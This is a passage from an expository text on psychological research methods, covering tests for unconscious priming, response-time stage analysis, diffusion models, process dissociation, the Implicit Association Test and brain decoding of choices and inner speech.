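More trials and a better statistical test would both help detect awareness. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, note that when everyone is guessing, the number of trials alone determines how much the scores should vary. A test can therefore calculate this variation instead of estimating it from the sample, which lets it detect awareness more often. They combine this test with one that also detects participants who score well below chance, perhaps because they can see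 the prime but have mixed up the keys. When they reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers, they found some above-chance performance that the usual tests had missed.

Even with these improvements, researchers still need to compare the two measures directly, by subtracting one d′ from the other and testing the difference. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment by Stein and colleagues, who showed masked faces and houses to 43 people in a brain scanner. The participants' own answers gave a d′ of 0.02, not significantly different from zero. The indirect measure, activity in a visual area of the brain, did distinguish faces from houses significantly, with an estimated d′ of 0.08. The difference between the two was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Because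 that interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that the brain activity carried more information than the answers, though it may have.

### Simple, sensitivity and double dissociations

Once both measures are on the same scale, a researcher can plot each experimental condition as a point, with the direct measure on the horizontal axis and the indirect measure on the vertical axis. The two measures are equal along the diagonal. A dissociation is a pattern in which they respond differently, and researchers use three main kinds as evidence of unconscious processing. The d′ values in the table are invented.

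| Dissociation | Example (direct, indirect) | Position on the plot | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | (0, 0.4) | On the vertical axis, above zero | The direct measure registers any conscious information about the feature, however little |
| Sensitivity | (0.3, 0.7) | Above the diagonal | The direct measure is at least as sensitive to conscious information as the indirect one |
| Double | (1.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7) | Two points joined by a line that slopes downwards | More conscious information never lowers either measure, on average |

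A simple dissociation rests on the very strong assumption that a direct measure of zero means there was no awareness. Schmidt compares this to trusting a steady reading from an old barometer whose needle sometimes sticks. Simple dissociations are also hard to produce because masks affect people very differently, so stimuli that leave one participant guessing may be easy for another.

A sensitivity dissociation does not require anyone to score zero on the direct measure, but its assumption can also fail. If participants see the prime briefly and forget it before they answer, the direct measure will miss conscious information that has already affected their response speed.

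The argument for a double dissociation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that conscious information is the only thing that affects either measure. In the example, the direct measure fell from 1.2 to 0.6, so the amount of conscious information must have fallen. But the indirect measure rose from 0.3 to 0.7, so it must also have risen. It cannot have done both, so at least one measure depends on something other than conscious information.

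This argument works even if participants can see the prime. They must see something of it in at least one condition, because otherwise the direct measure could not fall. Vorberg and colleagues found a double dissociation in a second experiment. Under some combinations of prime and mask duration, participants became worse at identifying the prime as the interval before the mask grew, and then improved again, while the priming effect increased throughout. Biafora and Schmidt later produced double dissociations deliberately by changing the mask's contrast along with the interval. The interval mainly controlled the amount of priming, and the contrast controlled how well participants could see the prime.

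In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and 30 colleagues object that a single process can also produce a double dissociation. Schmidt and colleagues reply that this could happen only if more information systematically moved one of the measures in the wrong direction, which they consider far-fetched. Their reply is reasonable, but priming effects do sometimes reverse. At some intervals between prime and target, people respond faster after an incongruent prime than after a congruent one, possibly because they are suppressing the response the prime triggered. Experimenters should therefore check for such reversals before taking a double dissociation as evidence of more than one process.

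The "something else" could also be conscious. Koster and colleagues asked people what they saw when a mask followed a prime, and participants described several effects, such as the prime seeming to rotate or to expand into the mask. Some of these effects became more common at longer intervals, while others became less common. Schmidt and Biafora conclude that the reports cannot all depend on one source of conscious information. Priming and identification might therefore depend on two different conscious sources. Asking people directly about the exact feature that causes the priming makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A double dissociation is therefore better evidence that there are two sources of information than that one of them is unconscious.

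### Selecting unaware people afterwards

It is difficult to make a whole group perform at chance, so many researchers test everyone and then analyse only the people or trials that seem to show no awareness. This is called post hoc selection. For example, in a well-known study of conditioning, Clark and Squire classed participants as unaware if they correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about the stimuli.

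This method is vulnerable to regression to the mean. Suppose that 100 people each do 100 forced-choice trials, and that all of them have a true accuracy of 55%. Their scores will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. About 18 of them will score 50% or lower, and a researcher who uses that cutoff will label them unaware. Those 18 will average about 48% on this test but about 55% if they take it again, because they were no less aware than the others and scored lower only by bad luck.

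Any priming effect in this subgroup is no evidence of unconscious processing. Yet the subgroup will usually show one if the whole group does, as Shanks demonstrated with 200 simulated participants. Their awareness scores correlated only weakly with their priming effects, at 0.28, and the average priming effect was 101 ms. Among the participants with awareness scores of zero or less, it was still 64 ms. The general rule is

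expected priming = r × awareness

where r is the correlation and both scores are in standard deviations from the group's average. People who are 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in priming. When the average priming effect is large, this still leaves them with a substantial one. Shanks and colleagues had earlier shown that models with a single underlying source of information reproduce the same pattern, so it does not require a separate unconscious process.

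### The dispute over selecting trials

Researchers also select trials. They ask for a visibility rating after each response and analyse only the trials with the lowest rating. Stockart and colleagues discuss the regression problem at length and propose ways to correct for it. Schmidt and colleagues report how many of the 32 coauthors agreed with each of their recommendations:

| Recommendation | Agreement |
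|---|---|
| Measure processing and awareness precisely enough | 100% |
| Define exactly what "unconscious processing" means | 100% |
| Justify the choice of measures, and interpret the results accordingly | 97% |
| Examine whether measurement error could have misclassified trials or people | 97% |
| Use both objective and subjective direct measures | 94% |
| Collect all the measures on every trial | 94% |
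| Use a forced choice about the relevant feature as the objective measure | 91% |
| Include trials with no stimulus | 91% |
| Do not count a rating of "brief glimpse" as unaware | 85% |
| Prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale as the subjective measure | 78% |

The coauthors did not vote on post hoc selection itself, but Schmidt and colleagues read the paper as condoning it. They argue that researchers should abandon the practice even if they can correct perfectly for regression to the mean.

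Their objection relies on the two bell curves. Someone may be quite good at telling left-pointing primes from right-pointing ones, with a d′ of 1. Random variation will still put her evidence near the midpoint between the curves on some trials, and if asked to rate how well she could tell the direction, she will say she has no idea. This happens at any level of sensitivity. A researcher who keeps only those trials has selected the ones where her evidence favoured neither answer, which doesn't show that she is unable to discriminate the stimulus.

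In Biafora and Schmidt's data, participants identified the prime correctly on 59.0% of the trials they gave the lowest rating and 93.3% of those they gave the highest. Over all trials they were right 68.8% of the time, a d′ of about 0.98. Accuracy has to be lower where the curves overlap most, so the 59%, though it may look close to chance, is not a separate measurement of sensitivity. Correcting for regression would also move the estimate of awareness further from zero, which would make a simple dissociation harder to claim.

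The recommendation to collect every measure on every trial also has a drawback. In the same experiment, participants first did the tasks separately. When they later had to respond to the target, identify the prime and rate its visibility on each trial, they responded to the target about 160 ms more slowly. They also identified the prime more accurately, possibly because of practice, since the combined task always came last. Priming increased with the interval in the separate task but decreased with it in the combined task.

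Some researchers trust visibility ratings more than forced choices. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that unconscious information may lead people to choose correctly. They found that primes rated as invisible affected only fast responses, whereas primes that people reported seeing affected slow ones too. This suggests that "invisible" ratings are not just cautious descriptions of primes that people saw.

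The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schmidt and colleagues' objection is decisive against the claim that people could not discriminate the prime, because only the whole set of trials can show that. It has less force against the claim that a person had no experience of the prime on a particular trial, and Schmidt and colleagues accept that visibility may really vary between trials. But that claim depends on how far one trusts the rating. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on the recommendations, Phillips predicts that even if all researchers followed the recommendations, they would keep disagreeing until they settled more basic theoretical questions.

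### What recent tests have found

Streicher and colleagues applied the direct comparison to 16 brain-imaging studies whose authors had all inferred unconscious processing. Brain activity was significantly more sensitive than the participants' answers in only eight of 80 experimental conditions, and the answers were significantly more sensitive in two. About four significant differences would be expected by chance. The eight favourable conditions came from three studies, and the largest difference was in a study of five people who did 77 trials each.

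Every choice in the reanalysis favored the indirect measure. However, the reanalysis had to estimate d′ from published statistics, using an assumption about how much people differ that came from a single dataset. Many of the comparisons were also imprecise. The other 70 conditions therefore show only that the original studies had too little evidence for their conclusion. Inferring that brain activity and answers carried equal information would repeat the mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. The reanalysis does not apply to studies that relied on visibility ratings.

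The opposite worry is that standard methods miss real unconscious effects. If a hidden prime speeds some people up and slows others down, the effects could cancel out in a group average. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) simulated 15 people with such mixed effects. The usual test detected nothing, while tests on individuals found a significant effect in 80% of them. Yaron and colleagues then applied several tests of this kind to 26 null results from eight studies of unconscious processing and found no hidden effects. This is informative because two of the tests revealed hidden effects in studies of other topics, such as visual search and confidence. But Yaron and colleagues chose experiments that had already failed to find an effect, so their results are not evidence against experiments that found one.

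The strongest recent evidence for unconscious priming comes from Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues' experiment with arrows. They tested only six people, but after careful training each did at least 3,360 trials of each task over five or six sessions. To keep participants from giving up, they included some trials with a 300-ms interval, which made the prime easy to see. They analysed each person separately using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that someone is performing at chance.

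All six participants showed no priming at 12.5 ms and clear priming at every longer interval. Their ability to identify the prime varied much more. The table shows the intervals between 12.5 and 75 ms that gave evidence of unconscious priming by the old criterion and by the direct comparison.

| Participant | Priming, with identification at chance | Indirect measure more sensitive than direct |
|---|---|---|
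| 1 | None | 50 and 62.5 ms |
| 2 | None | 37.5 ms |
| 3 | 25, 37.5 and 50 ms | 25 to 75 ms |
| 4 | 25 ms | 25 to 75 ms |
| 5 | 25 and 37.5 ms | 25 to 75 ms |
| 6 | None | 37.5 and 50 ms |

All six people therefore had an indirect advantage at one or more intervals, and three of them had it at an interval where they could not identify the prime at all. At 300 ms the advantage reversed for all six, as expected when the prime is plainly visible.

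In the main 2003 experiment, participants identified the prime no better than chance at any interval, even after more than 3,000 trials. In the new experiment, the group performed above chance at every interval and did better at longer ones. Training could plausibly explain the difference, but some participants were already above chance at the longer intervals in their first session, before any training. The earlier claim that priming is completely independent of awareness now seems less general.

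The new result also depends on the assumption that the direct task was at least as sensitive as the indirect one. Participants responded to the large arrow immediately but had to wait until 600 ms after it disappeared to report the small one. They may have forgotten some of what they saw, and some participants may have been worse than others at using what they saw to choose an answer. An experiment could reduce these problems by matching the timing of the two tasks and letting people give graded answers about the prime.

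Participant 5's results are harder to explain by assuming that the direct task was less sensitive. At 12.5 ms, this person identified the prime better than chance but showed no priming. At 25 ms, identification fell to chance but priming was clear. This is a double dissociation, so interpreting it does not require assuming that the two tasks are equally sensitive. However, these results come from one person at two intervals and need to be replicated before they can count as strong evidence.

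## Inferring mental steps from response times and errors

In the priming experiments, a difference of a few dozen milliseconds in response time showed that a hidden arrow had affected people's responses. Response times can also help an experimenter divide a process into steps, because each step takes time and some manipulations lengthen only one step. The experimenter has to measure these times because people's own estimates can leave out an entire delay, as they did in Corallo and colleagues' dual-task experiment.

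### Subtracting one task from another

In 1850 Helmholtz found that nerve impulses travel at only about 30 metres per second. As *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) explains, this suggested that thinking might also take a measurable time. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to measure it in 1868 by comparing three tasks. In the simple task, a person responds as soon as a signal appears. In the go/no-go task, she responds to one signal and ignores the others. In the choice task, each signal has its own response. Donders assumed that the tasks consist of these steps:

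simple = detect + respond

go/no-go = detect + identify + respond

choice = detect + identify + select a response + respond

Suppose the average times are 220, 260 and 310 ms. By subtraction, identifying the signal takes 40 ms and selecting a response takes 50 ms.

This works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion. The assumption can easily fail. Someone who responds only when two letters are the same (a go/no-go task) may look for sameness, and so compare the letters differently from someone who has to answer either way (a choice task). *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research* (Pachella, 1973) describes two tests of this assumption by Howard Egeth and colleagues. In one letter task, the go/no-go and choice versions gave very similar patterns of results, except that go/no-go responses were faster. In another,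 the patterns were strikingly different, and nobody could have known this in advance.

An experimenter who can add two steps separately can check the assumption with four tasks that include neither step, only the first, only the second, or both. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, points out that if the assumption holds, adding the first step should increase response time by the same amount whether or not the second is present. Even if the subtraction passes this test, the experimenter must already have a list of the steps in the task, which is often what she wants to find out.

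### Making one task harder in two ways

The American psychologist Saul Sternberg introduced the additive-factors method in 1969 to discover mental steps, which he called stages. The experimenter keeps the task the same and varies its difficulty in at least two ways. For example, participants might press a different key for each digit they see. Blurring the digits adds 50 ms to the average response time, and an awkward assignment of digits to keys adds 80 ms. The informative condition combines both difficulties. The times below are invented.

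| Condition | Average time if the factors affect separate stages | Average time if they share a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digits, easy keys | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Blurred digits, easy keys | 550 ms | 550 ms |
| Clear digits, awkward keys | 580 ms | 580 ms |
| Blurred digits, awkward keys | 630 ms | 680 ms |
| Joint effect | 130 ms | 180 ms |

If blurring lengthens only the identification of the digit, and the awkward keys lengthen only the choice of response, the total time is

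RT = A(blur) + B(keys)

where A and B are the durations of the two stages. Blurring then costs 50 ms whichever keys people use, and the joint effect is 50 + 80 = 130 ms. In the right-hand column, blurring costs 50 ms with easy keys but 100 ms with awkward ones. This interaction suggests that some stage is sensitive to both factors.

A joint effect of exactly 130 ms means the interaction is zero, but experiments can only estimate the interaction with some error. If the estimated interaction were 5 ms, with a 95% confidence interval from −45 to 55 ms, the data would fit both columns. Pachella warns that few response-time experiments are precise enough to establish additivity. He also advises against using medians, because the medians of two stages do not generally add up to the median of the total.

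The method can lead to conclusions that comparing tasks would miss. When Andries Sanders and colleagues varied the difficulty of separate stages within one task, sleep loss appeared to slow the identification of the stimulus but not the selection of a response. Some researchers had concluded that sleep loss affects all thinking, because it impairs performance on so many tasks. Sternberg suggests that this widespread impairment may be compatible with the Sanders result, because every task may include a perceptual step.

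### Scanning a memorised list

Sternberg's best-known use of response times was to study a process that takes well under a second. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), he showed eight students between one and six digits, one at a time. About two seconds later they saw a test digit and pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been in the list. They were wrong on only 1.3% of trials, so he looked at how long correct answers took.

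Each extra digit in the list added about 38 ms. The fitted line was

average time = 397 ms + 37.9 ms × number of digits

A second experiment, in which students kept the same list for many trials, gave a slope of 38.3 ms. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2023) reports that Sternberg later put the usual range at 35 to 45 ms.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at about 25 to 30 per second. The 397 ms covers the steps that do not depend on list length, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. Because response time rises in a straight line with list length, each added comparison seems to take the same time, which supports pure insertion in this case.

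Sternberg concluded that the search continues through the whole list even after a match. If people stopped at a match, they would make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in a list of n digits, and n comparisons when it was not, so the slope for "yes" answers would be half the slope for "no" answers. But for lists of two to six digits, the slopes differed by only about 3 ms per digit, no more than the measurement error. Searching the whole list could still be efficient if checking for a match is slow and would interrupt the scan each time.

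The students said they silently rehearsed the digits. Inner speech is only about a quarter as fast as the inferred scan, so Sternberg thought rehearsal was a separate process that kept the list in memory. If he was right, the students correctly reported that they rehearsed, but they did not report the search that produced their answers.

Later experiments found that lengthening the list slowed responses by the same amount regardless of how clear the test digit was, whether the answer was yes or no, and how often "yes" was correct. Sternberg proposed four stages: encoding the digit, comparing it with the list, choosing a response and carrying it out. Pachella notes that the descriptions of these stages and their order came from reasoning about what each factor was likely to affect, not from the data.

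The method was also useful in a dispute about the scan. John Theios and colleagues found that people responded faster to digits that appeared often, which is unexpected if every search covers the whole list. Other researchers then found that a digit's frequency interacted strongly with its clarity but not with the length of the list. Frequent digits therefore seem to be easier to encode, and the faster responses do not count against an exhaustive scan.

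### Accumulating evidence until a decision

The methods described so far rely on average times for correct answers and usually discard errors. This is risky because people can respond faster by accepting more mistakes. Pachella argues that even the usual error rate of 2 or 3% shows that people are hurrying slightly. If they are more cautious in one condition than in another, an experimenter may wrongly attribute the slower responses to an extra mental step.

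Evidence-accumulation models explain speed and errors together. In the most widely used one, the diffusion model, a person deciding between two answers collects noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes its three main parameters:

- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. It is low when the stimulus is hard to judge.
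- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart.
- The non-decision time is the time taken by everything else, such as encoding the stimulus and moving the hand.

If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then

proportion correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

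The average response time is this decision time plus the non-decision time. The table shows what happens when one parameter changes.

| Case | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Non-decision time | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 300 ms | 88% | 490 ms |
| Weaker evidence | 1 | 1 | 300 ms | 73% | 531 ms |
| More caution | 2 | 1.5 | 300 ms | 95% | 639 ms |
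| Slower encoding or movement | 2 | 1 | 350 ms | 88% | 540 ms |

Weaker evidence and slower movement increase the average time by similar amounts, but only weaker evidence reduces accuracy. Small differences in errors also matter in the model. If the cautious person moved the boundaries further apart, to 2, her accuracy would rise only from 95% to 98%, but she would take 143 ms longer.

*Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* explains that researchers usually fit the model to the full spread of response times as well as the averages. A longer non-decision time delays the fastest and slowest responses equally. A lower drift rate has little effect on the fastest responses but makes the slow ones much slower. Wider boundaries delay the fastest responses and stretch out the slow ones.

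In the simple version above, errors take as long on average as correct answers. If errors are slower, the quality of the evidence probably varies between trials, because trials with poor evidence produce both slow responses and many mistakes. If errors are faster, the starting point probably varies, because mistakes are most common when the evidence starts close to the wrong boundary.

These estimates describe a mental process only if the model suits the task. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists four assumptions: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and responses are fast. Experimenters can also test whether the parameters measure what they are supposed to. Asking people to be careful should mainly change the boundary separation, and making the stimulus harder to see should mainly change the drift rate.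 If asking people to be careful changed the drift rate instead, the drift rate would probably not be measuring only the quality of the evidence.

### Separating controlled and automatic memory

Errors can reveal mental processes even without response times. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation, which uses two sets of instructions to separate deliberate recollection from automatic influences of memory. Suppose people study a list that includes "motel" and later complete "mot__". In the inclusion condition, they may use a word from the list. In the exclusion condition, they must use a word that was not on it. If they write "motel" anyway, the word presumably came to mind but they did not recollect that it was on the list.

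Let C be the probability that controlled recollection produces the word, and A the probability that an automatic influence does. Then

inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

exclusion = A(1 − C)

Suppose people write the studied word 60% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The second equation then gives A = 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

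The term A(1 − C) is correct only if the two influences are independent, meaning that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person also recollects it. Sternberg notes that assuming independence is controversial. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman objected in 1995 that the influences may be correlated, for example because some words are easier to remember in both ways.

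This objection affects the estimate of A more than the estimate of C. If recollection works equally well under both instructions, C is 0.30 whether or not the influences are independent. But A could be anything from 0.30, if the two influences never produce the same word, to 0.60, if every recollected word also comes to mind automatically.

A correlation can also create a false dissociation. Suppose that every recollected word also comes to mind automatically, and that the true value of A is 0.60. Longer study then raises C from 0.30 to 0.45 and leaves A unchanged. Inclusion stays at 0.60, but exclusion falls to 0.15. The equations now give A as 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27. Longer study would seem to have weakened the automatic influence, even though it had no effect on it.

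In 1993, Jacoby and colleagues found that distracting people while they studied greatly reduced the estimate of C but hardly changed the estimate of A. A strong correlation between the two would normally have changed both estimates, so this result gives some support to the independence assumption in that task. Some people would also complete the stem as "motel" without having studied the word, so researchers have had to add guessing and response bias to the equations.

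### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998. In its best-known version, people sort faces and words with two keys. In one block, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. Another block reverses the pairings. Researchers interpret faster sorting in the first block as a sign that the person associates white people more strongly with pleasant things.

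The standard score is

D = (average time in the second block − average time in the first block) / standard deviation of the times in both blocks

D is 0.4 when the averages are 850 and 750 ms and the standard deviation is 250 ms. The usual procedure excludes responses slower than 10 seconds and people who respond in under 300 ms on more than a tenth of trials. It also adds a time penalty for errors.

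Many researchers took the scores as evidence of attitudes that people could not introspect, partly because the scores correlated only weakly with questionnaire answers. But measuring an attitude indirectly does not show that people cannot report it.

Unreliable measurement could also explain part of the weak correlation. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai reported that the test's internal consistency averaged about 0.8, but that scores from the same people on different occasions correlated at only about 0.5. If the test has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, their expected correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if both measured exactly the same attitude. The low retest correlation also makes a single score a poor basis for judging an individual.

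In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested access more directly by asking people to predict their scores on five such tests about different social groups. Each person's five predictions correlated with their five scores at above 0.5 on average, even though the scores agreed poorly with ordinary attitude questionnaires. People's intuitions about how others would score did not fully explain the accuracy of their predictions.

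This is strong evidence against treating the scores as a measure of attitudes that people cannot know about, but it does not show that people can observe the associations directly. A person might notice a slight unease when she sees a photograph and infer her score from that.

The score also combines several processes. In 2007, Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to the test and found that the harder pairing lowered the drift rate, made people more cautious, and lengthened the non-decision time. Differences between people in the attitude the test was meant to measure appeared mainly in the drift rate. Two people with the same attitude could therefore get different scores because one became more cautious.

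### Different mechanisms that predict the same data

Even very precise measurements may fit more than one mechanism. The psychologist James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a parallel search, which compares all the items at once, can produce the same response times as a serial search.

Suppose one comparison with full attention takes an average of 38 ms, and its chance of finishing in the next moment is the same however long it has already lasted. A serial search through four digits then takes an average of 4 × 38 = 152 ms. A parallel search might divide attention equally among the four digits. Each comparison then runs at a quarter of the speed, but because four are under way, the first still finishes after an average of 38 ms. If the other three then share all the attention, the next one takes another 38 ms on average, and so on, for the same average total of 152 ms. The spread of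 times is also the same for both searches, so no amount of data from this task could tell them apart.

Sternberg had ruled out a narrower class of parallel searches, in which the comparisons do not affect one another. If each of four simultaneous comparisons had full attention, the slowest would finish after an average of about 79 ms, and each added digit would add less time than the one before. His response times rose in a straight line instead, which excludes these parallel searches but not those in which the comparisons share a limited supply of attention.

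Researchers can learn more by varying the difficulty of two comparisons separately. In the table, an easy comparison always takes 100 ms and a hard one 150 ms. The interaction is the time with both comparisons hard, minus the two times with only one hard, plus the time with both easy.

| Type of search | Both easy | Only one hard | Both hard | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, completing both | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
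| Parallel, waiting for both | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | −50 ms |
| Parallel, stopping at the first to finish | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | +50 ms |

Townsend and Georgia Nozawa developed this test in 1995 and extended it to the whole distribution of response times. The test assumes that making one comparison harder does not change the speed of the other, but it can when the two comparisons share attention.

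The table also shows that two factors can interact when they affect separate processes that run at the same time, so an interaction need not mean a shared stage. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended Sternberg's method to tasks that combine serial and simultaneous processes. Such interactions are common in these tasks and can help reveal the order of the processes.

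Additive effects can likewise have more than one explanation. In some models, a later process starts before an earlier one has finished, yet the effects on the average response time add up. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), Sternberg accepts that additivity supports separate stages without proving them. He argues that every successful alternative so far still contains distinct processes that respond to different factors, so the evidence for separate processes is stronger than the evidence that they run one after another. The variance of response times can help to decide, because if the durations of two stages are independent, the factors should have additive effects on the variance as well as on the average.

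John Anderson raised a broader problem in 1978, during a dispute about whether mental images are like pictures or like descriptions. Suppose one theory says that people rotate an inner picture by a process T. Let f be a rule that translates every picture into its own description, and f⁻¹ the rule that translates it back. A rival theory can then say that people store descriptions and change them by the process

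T* = f T f⁻¹

A rival theory in which the mind uses descriptions instead of pictures can include a step equivalent to translating a description into a picture, rotating the picture, and translating the result back. If the first and last steps of the task change to match, the rival theory predicts the same answers. A person need not carry out the three operations separately, because any process that turns the same descriptions into the same results would do.

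Critics replied that the rival process might be absurdly complicated and need not take the right amount of time. Response times can therefore count against a particular combination of representation and process, even if they cannot identify the representation on its own. Researchers who study artificial networks have a similar problem when several circuits fit the same network. Anderson thought simplicity could be a reason to prefer one theory, but that perhaps only physiological evidence could settle whether people store pictures or descriptions.

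## Inferring mental processes from brain recordings, damage and stimulation

The method determines how far physiological evidence can settle a dispute like the one over mental images. Recordings show what information a region's activity carries. To find out whether anything depends on the region, investigators have to study people with damage to it, or disturb it and see what changes.

### Decoding a choice

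Decoding means training a program to predict something about a person from her brain activity. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used decoding to look for signs of a choice before the person was aware of choosing. Twelve people lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen is a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. The participants watched a letter that changed every half second, and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then picked the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. About nine times in ten, they placed the decision within a second of the press.

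The analysis went like this:

1. Label the trials. Each person did ten five-minute runs, and the researchers sorted the presses in each run into left and right.
2. Choose the features. The researchers took a small sphere of voxels and estimated each voxel's average response for left and for right presses, at 13 time points from 10 seconds before the decision to 16 seconds after it. At each time point, a run therefore supplied one left pattern and one right pattern.
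3. Hold out some data. They set one run aside.
4. Train a classifier on the other nine runs. A linear classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where x₁ is the first voxel's response and w₁ is its weight. A positive score means "left" and a negative one "right". Training finds the weights that best separate the nine left patterns from the nine right ones.
5. Test it on the run set aside, then repeat the procedure until every run has served as the test. This gives 20 predictions per person.
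6. Compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% here. The researchers did this for spheres all over the scanned area and at every time point, so they had to correct for the number of tests.

The third step is essential because only a classifier's accuracy on new data is informative. A sphere with a radius of three voxels contains up to 123 voxels, and a linear classifier with that many weights can almost always separate 18 patterns perfectly, even if they are pure noise.

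The chance level can also be higher than 50%. If someone pressed the left button 60% of the time, a program that always guessed "left" would be right 60% of the time. Soon and colleagues avoided this by using one activity pattern for each button per run, and by selecting volunteers who pressed the two buttons about equally often. A classifier can use any difference between the two sets of trials, so they also tried to predict the choice from head movements alone, and could not.

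### Activity seven seconds before a decision

Activity in two regions predicted the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. One was the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, and the other was around the precuneus, near the midline towards the back of the brain. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, so the researchers estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds.

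People probably did not decide ten seconds ahead and report it late. If they had, their motor cortex would likely have started to prepare the chosen hand then, but Soon and colleagues could decode the choice from motor cortex only around the time of the press. The lead is also much too long to be explained by small errors in judging when one decided, a common objection to earlier experiments in which the lead was a few hundred milliseconds.

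However, the early predictions were at best about 60% accurate. For a two-way choice, where chance is 50%, that accuracy removes only about 3% of the uncertainty. The classifier also worked with the average pattern for a run, and it would probably have done worse on single presses.

An early signal can weakly predict a choice before the person has decided. Suppose that a person's leaning moves at random between two boundaries, as in the diffusion model with a drift rate of zero, and that she presses "left" if it reaches the upper one first. The chance of this equals the leaning's current position as a fraction of the distance from the lower boundary to the upper one, so if it is 60% of the way up, she will press "left" 60% of the time. An observer who could measure her leaning at that point could predict her choice better than chance, although she has not yet made one.

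The low accuracy does not prove this account either, because a poor recording of a firm decision could also give 60%. The early signal might be a trace of previous choices. Soon and colleagues argued against this, partly because the sequences of presses looked random. But in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that people's previous presses in a similar task could predict the next one about as well as brain activity had.

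In a 2008 press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can reverse it. John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher, thought a late change of mind was possible but implausible, according to an interview quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010). In 2016 he, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with a game in which a computer detected the electrical activity that precedes a movement and then signalled the player to stop. People could cancel the movement until about 200 ms before it began. The experiment tested decisions about when to move, not which hand to use, but it shows that brain activity can predict an action without committing the person to it.

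### Decoding what people have not said

More recent decoders recover much richer content. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments. When participants imagined saying sentences, a decoder correctly identified up to 74% of the words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When they counted pink circles on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers, even though nobody had told them to count in words.

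Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) used fMRI to produce written descriptions of short videos that six people were watching or remembering. For videos they were watching, the description could be used to pick the correct video out of 100 about half the time. Some details in a description may not reflect the person's experience, because the language model that composes the text can add plausible words that don't come from the brain recordings.

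The participants in both studies could have said what they were counting or watching if asked. The claim that decoding can recover content a person cannot report is stronger, and it requires comparing the decoded content directly with the person's answers, as Streicher and colleagues did for masked stimuli.

### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers often reason less formally. They see activity in a region that other studies have linked to fear, say, and conclude that the participants were afraid. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), discussed this practice under the name "reverse inference". It is not deductively valid, because other processes may activate the same region, but it can provide some evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

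P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that use a process and 40% of tasks that do not. If the process was as likely as not beforehand, its probability after seeing the activity is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the process had only a 20% chance beforehand, the same activity raises it to 33%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 80 to 40, which measures how selective the region is. If the region were active in only 5% of the other tasks, its activity would raise a 50% chance to 94%.

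Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of imaging results, to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language processing. Many textbooks associate this area with language. Activity there raised the probability of language processing from an assumed 50% to about 69%.

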